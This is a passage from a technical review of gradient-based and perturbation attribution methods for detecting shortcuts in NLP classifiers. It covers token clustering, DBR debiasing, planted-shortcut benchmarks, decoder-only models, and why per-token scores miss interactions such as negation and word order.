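If a developer used SNLI to look for shortcuts in a classifier trained on MNLI, negation words would probably score high on both datasets. The comparison would then treat them as genuine and move them down the list, and the synonym test might never reach them. The comparison would do better with "cat", which signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of its premises describe photographs of dogs. Wang and colleagues tested their pipeline on sentiment and occupations, so they did not run into the problem of shared shortcuts, which may be common in language inference. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites earlier tests in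 which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

### Grouping texts by their top tokens

Ebert and colleagues combined scores in a way that needs no second dataset and keeps track of which tokens score high together. They computed Grad-L2 scores for each text, kept the five highest, and stored them in a vector with one position for each entry in BERT's vocabulary and zeros for all other tokens. Texts with the same important tokens have similar vectors, so a standard clustering algorithm can group them. The developer reads the top tokens of each group instead of the highlights in each text.

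They tried this on 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled negative, divided into five groups. Four of the groups had top tokens like "terrible", "worst" and "boring". In the fifth, which contained 5% of the reviews, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". They read those reviews and found ratings such as "4 / 10".

To measure how complete the group was, they used a set of text patterns to search the sample for ratings and found them in 245 reviews. The group contained half of these reviews, and 98% of the reviews in the group had a rating. In most of the reviews the group missed, at most one digit was among the top five tokens. BERT may have relied less on the rating in those reviews, or Grad-L2 may have failed to register it.

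The choice of score mattered far more here than it had for Wang and colleagues. With Integrated Gradients, the best group contained only 16% of the reviews with ratings, and 13% of the reviews in that group had a rating. This was no better than grouping reviews by words statistically associated with the predicted label.

The method also found a phrase in a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. A plot of the vectors showed a dense cluster of harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and a page title. Software had generated these comments, which made up more than 1% of the test set. A statistical measure of association did not link either word on its own to the harmless label.

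In another experiment, Ebert and colleagues collected the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments. Inserting one of them at a random place in a harmless comment raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. Words chosen by statistical association raised it by 31 points, and a list of identity terms by 6. So the scores identified words that affected the classifier's predictions. But the ten words were swear words and insults, such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier should respond to. A developer would still have to judge which influential words are shortcuts.

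### Training against the highest-scoring tokens

Some methods act on the scores automatically, without that judgment. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, used Integrated Gradients to score the tokens in each training example, and treated the three highest-scoring tokens as shortcuts. They then trained a new BERT to give similar predictions with and without those tokens.

This carries an obvious risk. In "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", one of the top tokens may be "excellent", and a classifier should not learn to ignore it. Li, Tang and colleagues tried to limit the damage by hiding the tokens only some of the time. They trained a very small network to predict the label from the three tokens alone. If its prediction was confident, they took the example to contain a strong shortcut and hid the tokens with a higher probability. The new BERT minimised

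$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}}, p_{\text{original}})$$

where the first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the predictions for the two versions are.

Tests of the method, DBR, covered three tasks: language inference (MNLI), checking claims against evidence (FEVER), and recognising duplicate questions (QQP). The tests for each task also included test sets on which the usual shortcuts fail.

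| Training data | Test set | BERT | DBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MNLI | HANS | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| MNLI | MNLI-hard | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| FEVER | FEVER | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER | Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 66.4% |
| QQP | QQP | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| QQP | PAWS | 33.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy rose on all the harder tests and hardly changed on the ordinary ones. On HANS, one rival scored 68.7% and another tied DBR at 68.6%, although the paper's text says DBR beat all its rivals there. DBR's advantage over those two was on ordinary MNLI pairs, where they scored only 81.8% and 81.4%. On PAWS, the best rival reached 57.4%, far ahead of DBR, but lost almost 6 points on ordinary questions.

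The gain on HANS also calls for some caution, because differences between training set-ups can be larger than the improvement from DBR. The plain BERT in this comparison scored 62.4%, whereas Min and colleagues' runs averaged 52%.

The results also don't establish that the three tokens were shortcuts. The small network predicted 97% of MNLI labels from them, which is better than BERT does on new pairs with the whole text. This figure is probably inflated, because the test pairs came from BERT's training data and the true label helped to select the tokens. Sometimes hiding influential tokens might make a classifier more robust even if many of them are genuine evidence for the label, since the classifier would have to use more of the text.

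### Where phrases drop out

Wang and colleagues introduce their pipeline with two examples, "Spielberg" and "New York Subway". In the second, a classifier gives a negative label to a sentence that praises the subway for being faster than buses, because the phrase had often appeared with negative labels in training. But the pipeline ranks single words, so it could find "New", "York" and "Subway" only as separate words.

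Averaging scores over a corpus makes multi-word shortcuts harder to find. The word "new" appears in many sentences that have nothing to do with the subway, so its average score can be ordinary even if it scores high in this phrase. The words "out" and "of" in "3 out of 10" have the same problem. The synonym test also replaces one word at a time, so it never removes the whole phrase.

In a footnote, Wang and colleagues suggest extending the method to phrases by summing the attention scores over a span of text. They did this for words that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces but did not test it on phrases. A developer would first have to decide which spans to score. A review of 200 tokens contains 594 runs of two to four tokens, and most of those runs would be too rare in the corpus to give a reliable average. A single high-scoring token would also raise the sum for every span containing it,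 so "Spielberg is a" could outrank a real phrase. The sum also would not show whether the tokens affect the prediction as a combination or only individually.

Ebert and colleagues' groups come closer, because "3", "/" and "10" appear side by side in the list of top tokens. But the vectors record only which tokens scored high, so a review with those tokens scattered across three paragraphs could have the same vector as one that ends in "3 / 10". Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect patterns that depend on word order, position or length. The developer has to read the reviews to discover that the tokens form a rating.

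Overlap between two sentences is even harder to see in such lists. DBR improved BERT's accuracy on HANS, where the shortcut is overlap, perhaps because hiding a few tokens also removes some of the matches between the sentences. But when Li, Tang and colleagues listed the tokens most strongly associated with each MNLI label, they found "not", "no" and "never" for contradiction and "the", "and" and "can" for entailment. A developer reading the entailment list would have little reason to suspect the classifier was matching words between the premise and the hypothesis.

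## How well gradient scores recover planted shortcuts

Searches of real datasets can't show how much the scores miss, because nobody has a complete list of what the classifier has learned. Bastings and colleagues therefore tested the scores on planted shortcuts. They inserted made-up tokens into the training texts so that these tokens determined the label, and checked that the classifier had learned the rule. Then they measured how often each method ranked the planted tokens at the top.

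### The planted rules

They tested three kinds of shortcut, each in its own copy of the training data:

- **Single token.** The token #0 means label 0, and the token #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third made-up token, the context token, is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** #0 and #1 are both in the text, and the one that comes first determines the label.

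To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random places, and set the label according to the rule. The two tokens of a two-token shortcut were at most 50 tokens apart. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers didn't tune this figure, but chose it so that the classifier would see enough examples to learn the rule without getting worse at its ordinary task.

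For the two-token shortcuts, they also added decoys, which are ordinary texts that contain only one of the two tokens and keep their original label. Two of the researchers, Filippova and Ebert (2022), give an example in a blog post with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first, even though the sentence is positive. The decoy version, with only "zeroa", keeps the original label of 1.

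They planted the shortcuts in three datasets: the single sentences of SST-2, the much longer IMDB reviews, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time and carries information forward, on each version.

They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained the full shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for the LSTM. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

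This is good evidence that the models relied on the planted tokens, but weaker evidence that they needed both tokens of a pair. A model could label every ordered-pair text correctly by finding the first planted token and ignoring the second. The decoys discouraged this rule because it would mislabel many of them, but Bastings and colleagues don't report accuracy on decoys. The models probably learned the intended rules, because some methods ranked both tokens at the top for most texts.

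### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. If $D$ is the set of test texts, $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in text $x$, and $G(x)$ the planted ones, then

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Mean rank is the average number of tokens a developer would have to read, from the top of the ranking down, to see all the planted ones.

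Suppose a method ranks "onea" first, "charming" second and "zeroa" third in the example above. One of the top two tokens is planted, so the precision is 0.5, and the rank is 3. If "zeroa" were last of the seven tokens, the precision would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 7. A perfect ranking has a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

Precision at $k$ uses the size of the shortcut, which a developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't know, so the mean rank is closer to a developer's situation in that respect.

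### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Each cell in the table gives precision at $k$ for SST-2, IMDB and the Wikipedia comments, in that order. Integrated Gradients used the logit and 100 steps, with the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
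| BERT | Grad-L2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
| LSTM | Grad-L2 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
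| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.79 / 0.78 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

On BERT, Grad-L2's precision was 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine tests. Its lowest was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB. The mean rank in that test still rounded to 2, so when one of the two tokens was missing from the top two, it was usually just below them. LIME was as good as Grad-L2 at finding single tokens in BERT but often missed the second token of a pair. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, a developer using LIME would have had to read 97 tokens on average to find both.

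On the LSTM, Grad-L2 had a precision of about 0.5 for every two-token shortcut, which usually means it found one token and missed the other. The missed token could be far down the list. For the ordered pair in IMDB, the mean rank was 50.

Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM. It found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.76 on SST-2 and 0.35 on IMDB when the label also depended on a context token. On IMDB the mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random ranking. This may be because the ranking puts tokens that support the prediction first, so a planted token with a strongly negative score ends up near the bottom.

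Gradient times input looked flawless when tested only on single-token shortcuts in an LSTM, but it found at most 59% of the same tokens in BERT. Bastings and colleagues conclude that a result for one model or one kind of shortcut can't be assumed to hold for another.

The paper suggests that Grad-L2 worked so well on BERT because BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make the gradients less noisy, but it does not test this explanation. All its results come from a single training run per model, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

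### Norms, baselines and mask tokens

The settings of a method sometimes mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, replacing the length of the gradient vector with its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) gave the same precision. But averaging the entries reduced precision from almost 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative derivatives cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time.

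The precision of Integrated Gradients depended heavily on its baseline. For single-token shortcuts in IMDB, its precision on BERT was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zero vectors, and 0.28 with the padding token that fills up short inputs. On SST-2, however, the padding token did slightly better than the mask token for single tokens (0.79 against 0.71), but much worse for pairs. Using the probability instead of the logit also lowered precision in most cases, for example from 0.69 to 0.27 for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments with the mask baseline. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

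Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero vectors had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine tests. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that following the path from zero adds nothing to a single gradient. But the match is surprisingly close for such a nonlinear network, and the two methods gave different results on the LSTM, so the match might have something to do with how the researchers implemented Integrated Gradients for BERT.

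LIME's results also depend on what replaces the tokens it hides. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST-2, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT sees the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token. LIME also did better with more altered copies, finding 67% of the single tokens in the Wikipedia comments with 100 copies and 98% with 1,000.

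A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no known answer to tune these settings against. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) omits Integrated Gradients from its comparison partly for this reason. Grad-L2 has an advantage here because it doesn't require choosing a baseline, mask token or number of steps.

### What a perfect score means

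Precision compares two sets of tokens, so a method gets full marks on the ordered-pair test if "zeroa" and "onea" are its top two tokens in either order, even though the label depends on which comes first in the text. The same top two tokens would also get full marks if each affected the label separately, or if one mattered only when the other was present. A precision of 1.00 therefore means that Grad-L2 consistently lists the right tokens, but it doesn't show how the model combines them.

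Bastings and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that token scores do not show a model's logic or the interactions between its inputs, and that such scores alone will hardly ever fully explain a prediction. They also left out newer methods designed to take interactions into account.

Listing the right tokens is still useful. A developer who repeatedly sees two odd tokens at the top can compare the labels of texts that contain both, and would probably soon notice that the order matters. This would be harder if the tokens were ordinary words like "but" and "still", which are less conspicuous than "Zeroa" and might not make the developer suspect a shortcut.

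The planted shortcuts were also easier to detect than most natural ones. Their tokens were new to the vocabulary, so BERT had learned no meaning for them in pretraining, and the full shortcut always gave the right label. Natural cues are weaker, and the rest of the text can point to a different label. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. But when Ebert and colleagues grouped real IMDB reviews by their top Grad-L2 tokens, they found only half of the reviews that contained ratings.

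The test also did not include shortcuts of more than two tokens, shortcuts whose tokens had to be adjacent, as in "3 out of 10", or shortcuts based on overlap between two sentences. In their blog post, Filippova and Ebert recommend Grad-L2 for BERT classifiers with a single input text and say that researchers should repeat the experiment for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap.

### Decoder-only language models

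Most language models newer than BERT are decoder-only. They process text from left to right and predict the next token, so each token's vector contains no information from later tokens. A developer can use such a model as a classifier by asking for a label and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The developer then usually computes the gradient of the difference between these two probabilities.

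Integrated Gradients has an extra problem in these models because they have no mask token to use as a baseline. Developers have to use something like zero vectors or the padding token, which the model has not learned to treat as missing text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper, makes this objection to methods that replace tokens with a baseline unlike anything in the training data. It also criticises gradients because sensitivity to a tiny change may not match the effect of replacing a whole token.

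In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews to plant shortcuts in GPT-2, a decoder-only model. Integrated Gradients was worse at separating the planted names from random names than both LIME and a score based on the model's attention heads. They did not test Grad-L2.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests larger models with a known answer by planting the decisive information in the prompt instead of the training data. A prompt might show that "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both doubling the letters and adding two. Another example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", rules out doubling. The model then has to apply the rule to "i". Ye and colleagues added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example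 was among the top two.

Ye and colleagues tested six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm of the gradient was the best on most tasks and Integrated Gradients the worst. A gradient norm was also the best choice on BERT, but Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline did at least as well there as gradient times input. No method worked reliably on all of Ye and colleagues' tasks, and the gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models. It worked less well on longer prompts, while the gradient methods did equally well or improved as prompts grew.

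Some apparent failures may be due to the test. When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example from one task, Gemma-2-2B still got 98% of the answers right if the correct rule was the one it preferred by default, and almost none right otherwise. In the first case the model hardly needed the decisive example, so a faithful method might well have given that example a low score. Even deleting each example in turn and measuring the effect identified the decisive one only 56% of the time in this task, compared with 92% in the letter-adding task.

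Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used real text without planted shortcuts in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. Their approach resembles MiCE, Ross and colleagues' editing method. They blanked out the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and had a second model fill the gaps to flip the prediction. If the prediction didn't flip, they blanked out more tokens, up to 50%. A method that finds the tokens the model relies on should need fewer blanks. The table shows the average percentage of tokens blanked out for two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on the task and one trained only to follow general instructions.

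| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 33.4% | 31.0% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

Grad-L2 was clearly better than a random order on the fine-tuned model, but its lead shrank to about 3 points on the instruction-tuned one. On a third dataset, of news articles, no method consistently beat a random order on the instruction-tuned model. Integrated Gradients did about as well as a random order on the fine-tuned model, but this was not a fair test, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps and the method's inventors found that it usually needs at least 20.

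Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in another common type of test. These tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score and measure how much the output changes, so a method that gives most tokens high scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept about 80 tokens on average and gradient methods about 20, so the random scores did better on one of the two standard measures.

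Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text on average. They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-3.1. After this correction, the gradient methods did better than random scores, on average, at choosing which tokens to keep. But on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, removing the tokens scored highest by gradient times input or Integrated Gradients changed the output slightly less than removing tokens at random. Removing those scored highest by plain gradients changed it only a little more than random removal.

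Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. This is a problem for debugging, because a developer reads only the top of the ranking. Huang and Chan are not sure whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. In a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive", their own method, which combines gradients with attention, highlighted the whole phrase, while the others tended to mark "positive" or words near it. This is a single chosen example, but it illustrates how a top-ranked word can mislead a developer.

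Part of the difficulty may be that evidence in a real review is spread out and repetitive. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that all the methods it compares with its own, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, get much worse on IMDB, where many tokens contribute to the sentiment. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a mechanism that could contribute to this. If a model pays equal attention to two tokens that carry the same information, shifting attention from one to the other leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient for that shift is close to zero even though the model uses the information.

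*GrAInS* (2025) found Integrated Gradients, rather than a simpler gradient score, the most reliable gradient method for both language models and models that also process images. But it used token scores to choose how to adjust behaviour while the model runs, not to find shortcuts, and the best method may depend on the purpose as well as the model.

None of these experiments repeats the token-in-context or ordered-pair test on a large decoder-only model, so the near-perfect results for Grad-L2 on BERT may not hold for a classifier built on Llama or Gemma. A developer who wants to use gradient scores on such a classifier could plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data and see which method finds it. This takes little compute for models of BERT's size; all of Bastings and colleagues' experiments together took 35 hours on Google's TPU chips.

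## Why one score per token cannot state a combination

A ranking can put the right tokens at the top, as Grad-L2 usually did for BERT, without showing how the model combines them. Two words can jointly affect a prediction in many ways, some of which produce identical scores.

### Three rules with the same scores

Suppose a classifier's output depends on only two words. Let $a$ be 1 if the first word is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ do the same for the second word. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but one per word is enough here. The classifier could follow any of these rules:

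- **Separate effects**, $f = (a+b)/2$: each word adds ½ to the output, whether or not the other is present.
- **Both needed**, $f = ab$: the output is 1 only if both words are present.
- **Either is enough**, $f = a+b-ab$: the output is 1 if at least one word is present.

Every rule outputs 1 for a text with both words and 0 for a text with neither. The rules differ only on texts with just one of the words.

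With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients moves $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1 at the same pace and averages the gradient along the way. If both words are needed, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages ½. If either word is enough, the gradient is $1-b$, which falls from 1 to 0 and also averages ½.

| | Separate effects | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
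| Output with one word | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Gradient at the input | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last row gives the interaction:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

It is positive when the words need each other, negative when they are redundant, and zero when their effects simply add up.

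Other methods give the same equal scores. Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues required that inputs playing the same role get the same score. In this example the scores must add up to 1 and the two words are interchangeable, so any method that meets both requirements must give each word ½. Shapley values meet both, and are calculated by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. LIME also gives each word a weight of ½ under all three rules if it deletes each word half the time and counts all the altered copies equally.

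Plain gradients do differ between the rules. Their sum is 1, 2 or 0, while the output rises by 1 each time, so a developer who saw a mismatch would know that the effects don't simply add up. But in a text of 200 tokens, the mismatch would combine the interactions among all the tokens, and the developer couldn't tell from it which tokens were responsible.

Adding up the scores of a phrase doesn't help either, because the Integrated Gradients scores add up to 1 under all three rules.

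Even the equal split is partly a convention. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje object that giving all the credit to one input can hide that both matter.

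The same thing can happen with ordinary words. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) imagine a sentiment model that outputs 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it outputs 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0 if the review contains none of these. For a review with both "good" and "nice", the output is 0.7, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Nice" alone would also have given 0.7, but a developer who sees these values might think the model adds the two words together.

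If the review contains "nice" and "very good", the output is 0.9. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The model used the phrase "very good" and ignored "nice", yet a developer who read only the top two tokens would see "good" and "nice". These values are exact, so calculation error did not cause the misleading ranking.

### Redundant words and saturation

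When either word is enough for the prediction, both gradients are zero. This is the worst case for a developer searching with Grad-L2, because both words drop to the bottom of the ranking even though together they determine the prediction.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output. If a text model behaves the same way, a developer who checks the gradients by deleting one word at a time may wrongly conclude that neither word matters. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem and gives each input a score of ½.

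Saturation can affect a whole text. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tests attribution methods on LSTMs whose rules are known. When a network was almost completely saturated, gradient times input gave every token a score of zero. Saturation affected Integrated Gradients much less. But as the two-word example shows, Integrated Gradients can identify redundant cues without showing that they are redundant.

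The function that turns logits into probabilities also saturates. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds (the logit in a two-class sigmoid model) from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Suppose that removing the other sign as well lowered the logit by the same amount again, to 1.1 (a probability of 0.750). The interaction would be 0 for the logit, meaning the signs have separate effects, but about −0.15 for the probability, which would make them look partly redundant. A claim that two tokens interact therefore needs to specify the scale.

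### Negation

Negation is a more familiar kind of combination. Let $s$ be 1 if a text contains "good", −1 if it contains "bad", and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be 1 if it contains "not". A classifier that handles negation correctly could compute

$$f = s(1-2n)$$

The output is 1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". For "not good", the gradient with respect to $s$ is $1-2n$, which falls from 1 to −1 along the path and averages 0. The gradient with respect to $n$ is $-2s$, which averages −1. So Integrated Gradients gives "good" a score of 0 and "not" a score of −1, although "not" on its own has no effect on the output.

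A classifier with the shortcut $f = -n$ treats "not" as a negative word and ignores everything else. For "not good", it gives the same output and Integrated Gradients scores as the correct rule. Their outputs differ on "not bad", which gets 1 from the correct rule and −1 from the shortcut. The identical scores on "not good" are an important failure for debugging, because negation words are among the best-known shortcuts in natural language inference.

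Plain gradients do better here. Under the correct rule, Grad-L2 gives "not" a score of 2 and "good" a score of 1, while under the shortcut it gives "good" a score of 0. A positive score for "good" shows that the classifier used the word, but it does not show that "not" reversed the word's effect.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) compared two trained networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a simpler network labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. Scores for pairs of words helped explain the difference. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, while the simpler network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

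Janizek and colleagues also used a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, their effects cancel and the output returns to its baseline. Integrated Gradients gave the two inputs the same scores when both were on as when both were off. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues more broadly that gradient-based methods generally cannot capture conflicts between inputs accurately.

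*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a 760-parameter transformer that adds or subtracts two whole numbers between −9 and 9. When a token is hidden, the network predicts the average result over the tokens that could take its place. In "3 − 4", hiding either the minus sign or the 4 should therefore give about 3, because the positive and negative possibilities cancel. The exact Shapley values would be 3 for the "3", −2 for the minus sign and −2 for the "4". These add up to the right answer, −1, but a minus sign doesn't contribute −2 in any ordinary sense, because its effect depends entirely on the number after it.

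### The same words in another order

In the ordered-pair test by Bastings and colleagues, Integrated Gradients could divide the support for the predicted label equally between the two planted tokens, whichever came first. Two texts with opposite labels would then have the same words highlighted in the same colours. Measuring support for a fixed label instead would reverse both colours in one of the texts, but the highlighting still wouldn't show that the order of the tokens determined the prediction.

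In BERT, Grad-L2 also can't distinguish sensitivity to a word from sensitivity to its place in the text. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, so the gradient is the same for the position vector and the embedding.

On many tasks, losing word order may not matter much. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and the related network ALBERT on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They selected texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, balanced the two labels so that guessing would give 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each text. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed correct, averaged over the three networks.

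| Task | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 51% | 72% |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 76% | 86% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 83% | 87% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 84% | 97% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 84% | 98% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer the question?) | 89% | 94% |

Pham and colleagues also compared LIME scores before and after shuffling, using RoBERTa. On four of the tasks, the average size of a word's score changed by only about 0.008. It fell by 0.019 on RTE and 0.036 on CoLA, where order matters more. They chose texts whose labels had stayed the same through five shuffles, so the scores are probably more stable than in a random sample. Still, the results suggest that a sentiment classifier often comes close to adding up the contributions of individual words, in which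 case a list of token scores loses little information.

On other tasks, ignoring word order is the problem. One noun swap in QQP produced "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A classifier that matches this with a sensible question about smoking and cancer is relying on shared words. Its top tokens might be "marijuana" and "cancer", which a careful reader would also pick, so the highlights would give the developer no reason to suspect a shortcut.

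### What a list of scores leaves out

A text of 200 tokens has 200 token scores but 19,900 pairs of tokens and about 1.3 million sets of three, each of which could have its own interaction. Most of these interactions are probably negligible, but a reader cannot identify the exceptions from the token scores.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) generalize this argument in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They consider whether the scores of a set of tokens add up to the change in the output when those tokens are removed. They prove that five methods, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, meet this condition for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

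Under the "both needed" rule, removing either word lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. One score per token cannot predict all three changes, because each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1.

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied outputs that depend on products of many inputs. They summed the errors over every set of inputs that could be added or removed, and found that even the best choice of one score per input left a total error that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. But the number of sets doubles with each extra input, so the total would grow exponentially even if the average error per set stayed the same. Their more useful result for finding shortcuts is that scoring groups of inputs instead can reduce the error to zero, provided that the groups match the products.

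One score per token may be enough for a simple model. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network on IMDB by removing random sets of words. The scores predicted the resulting changes in output about as well as possible for sets of almost every size, and all the attribution methods gave equivalent results. In that network, each word contributed to the output independently of its context. When applied to an LSTM trained on the same reviews, the methods no longer agreed.

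### Transformers average their tokens

BERT and most current language models are transformers. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that, except in trivial cases, a transformer cannot represent a model that gives each token a weight and adds up the weights.

Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, using a function called softmax to make the weights add up to 1. Suppose a text consists only of the word "perfect", repeated several times. The average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the output for "perfect perfect perfect" is the same as for "perfect". The same reasoning applies to every further layer. In an additive model, each repetition would raise the output.

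The proof leaves out the position numbers that real transformers add to their embeddings. With these, a network could in principle count the repetitions, but Leemann and colleagues argue that learning to undo the averaging for every possible text is unrealistic. They tested this by training unmodified transformers on artificial texts in which ten words had fixed weights. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5, so a text containing it once should have given 1.5, and twice, 3. The transformers' outputs hardly changed with the number of repetitions, while a simpler network without attention came close to the right values.

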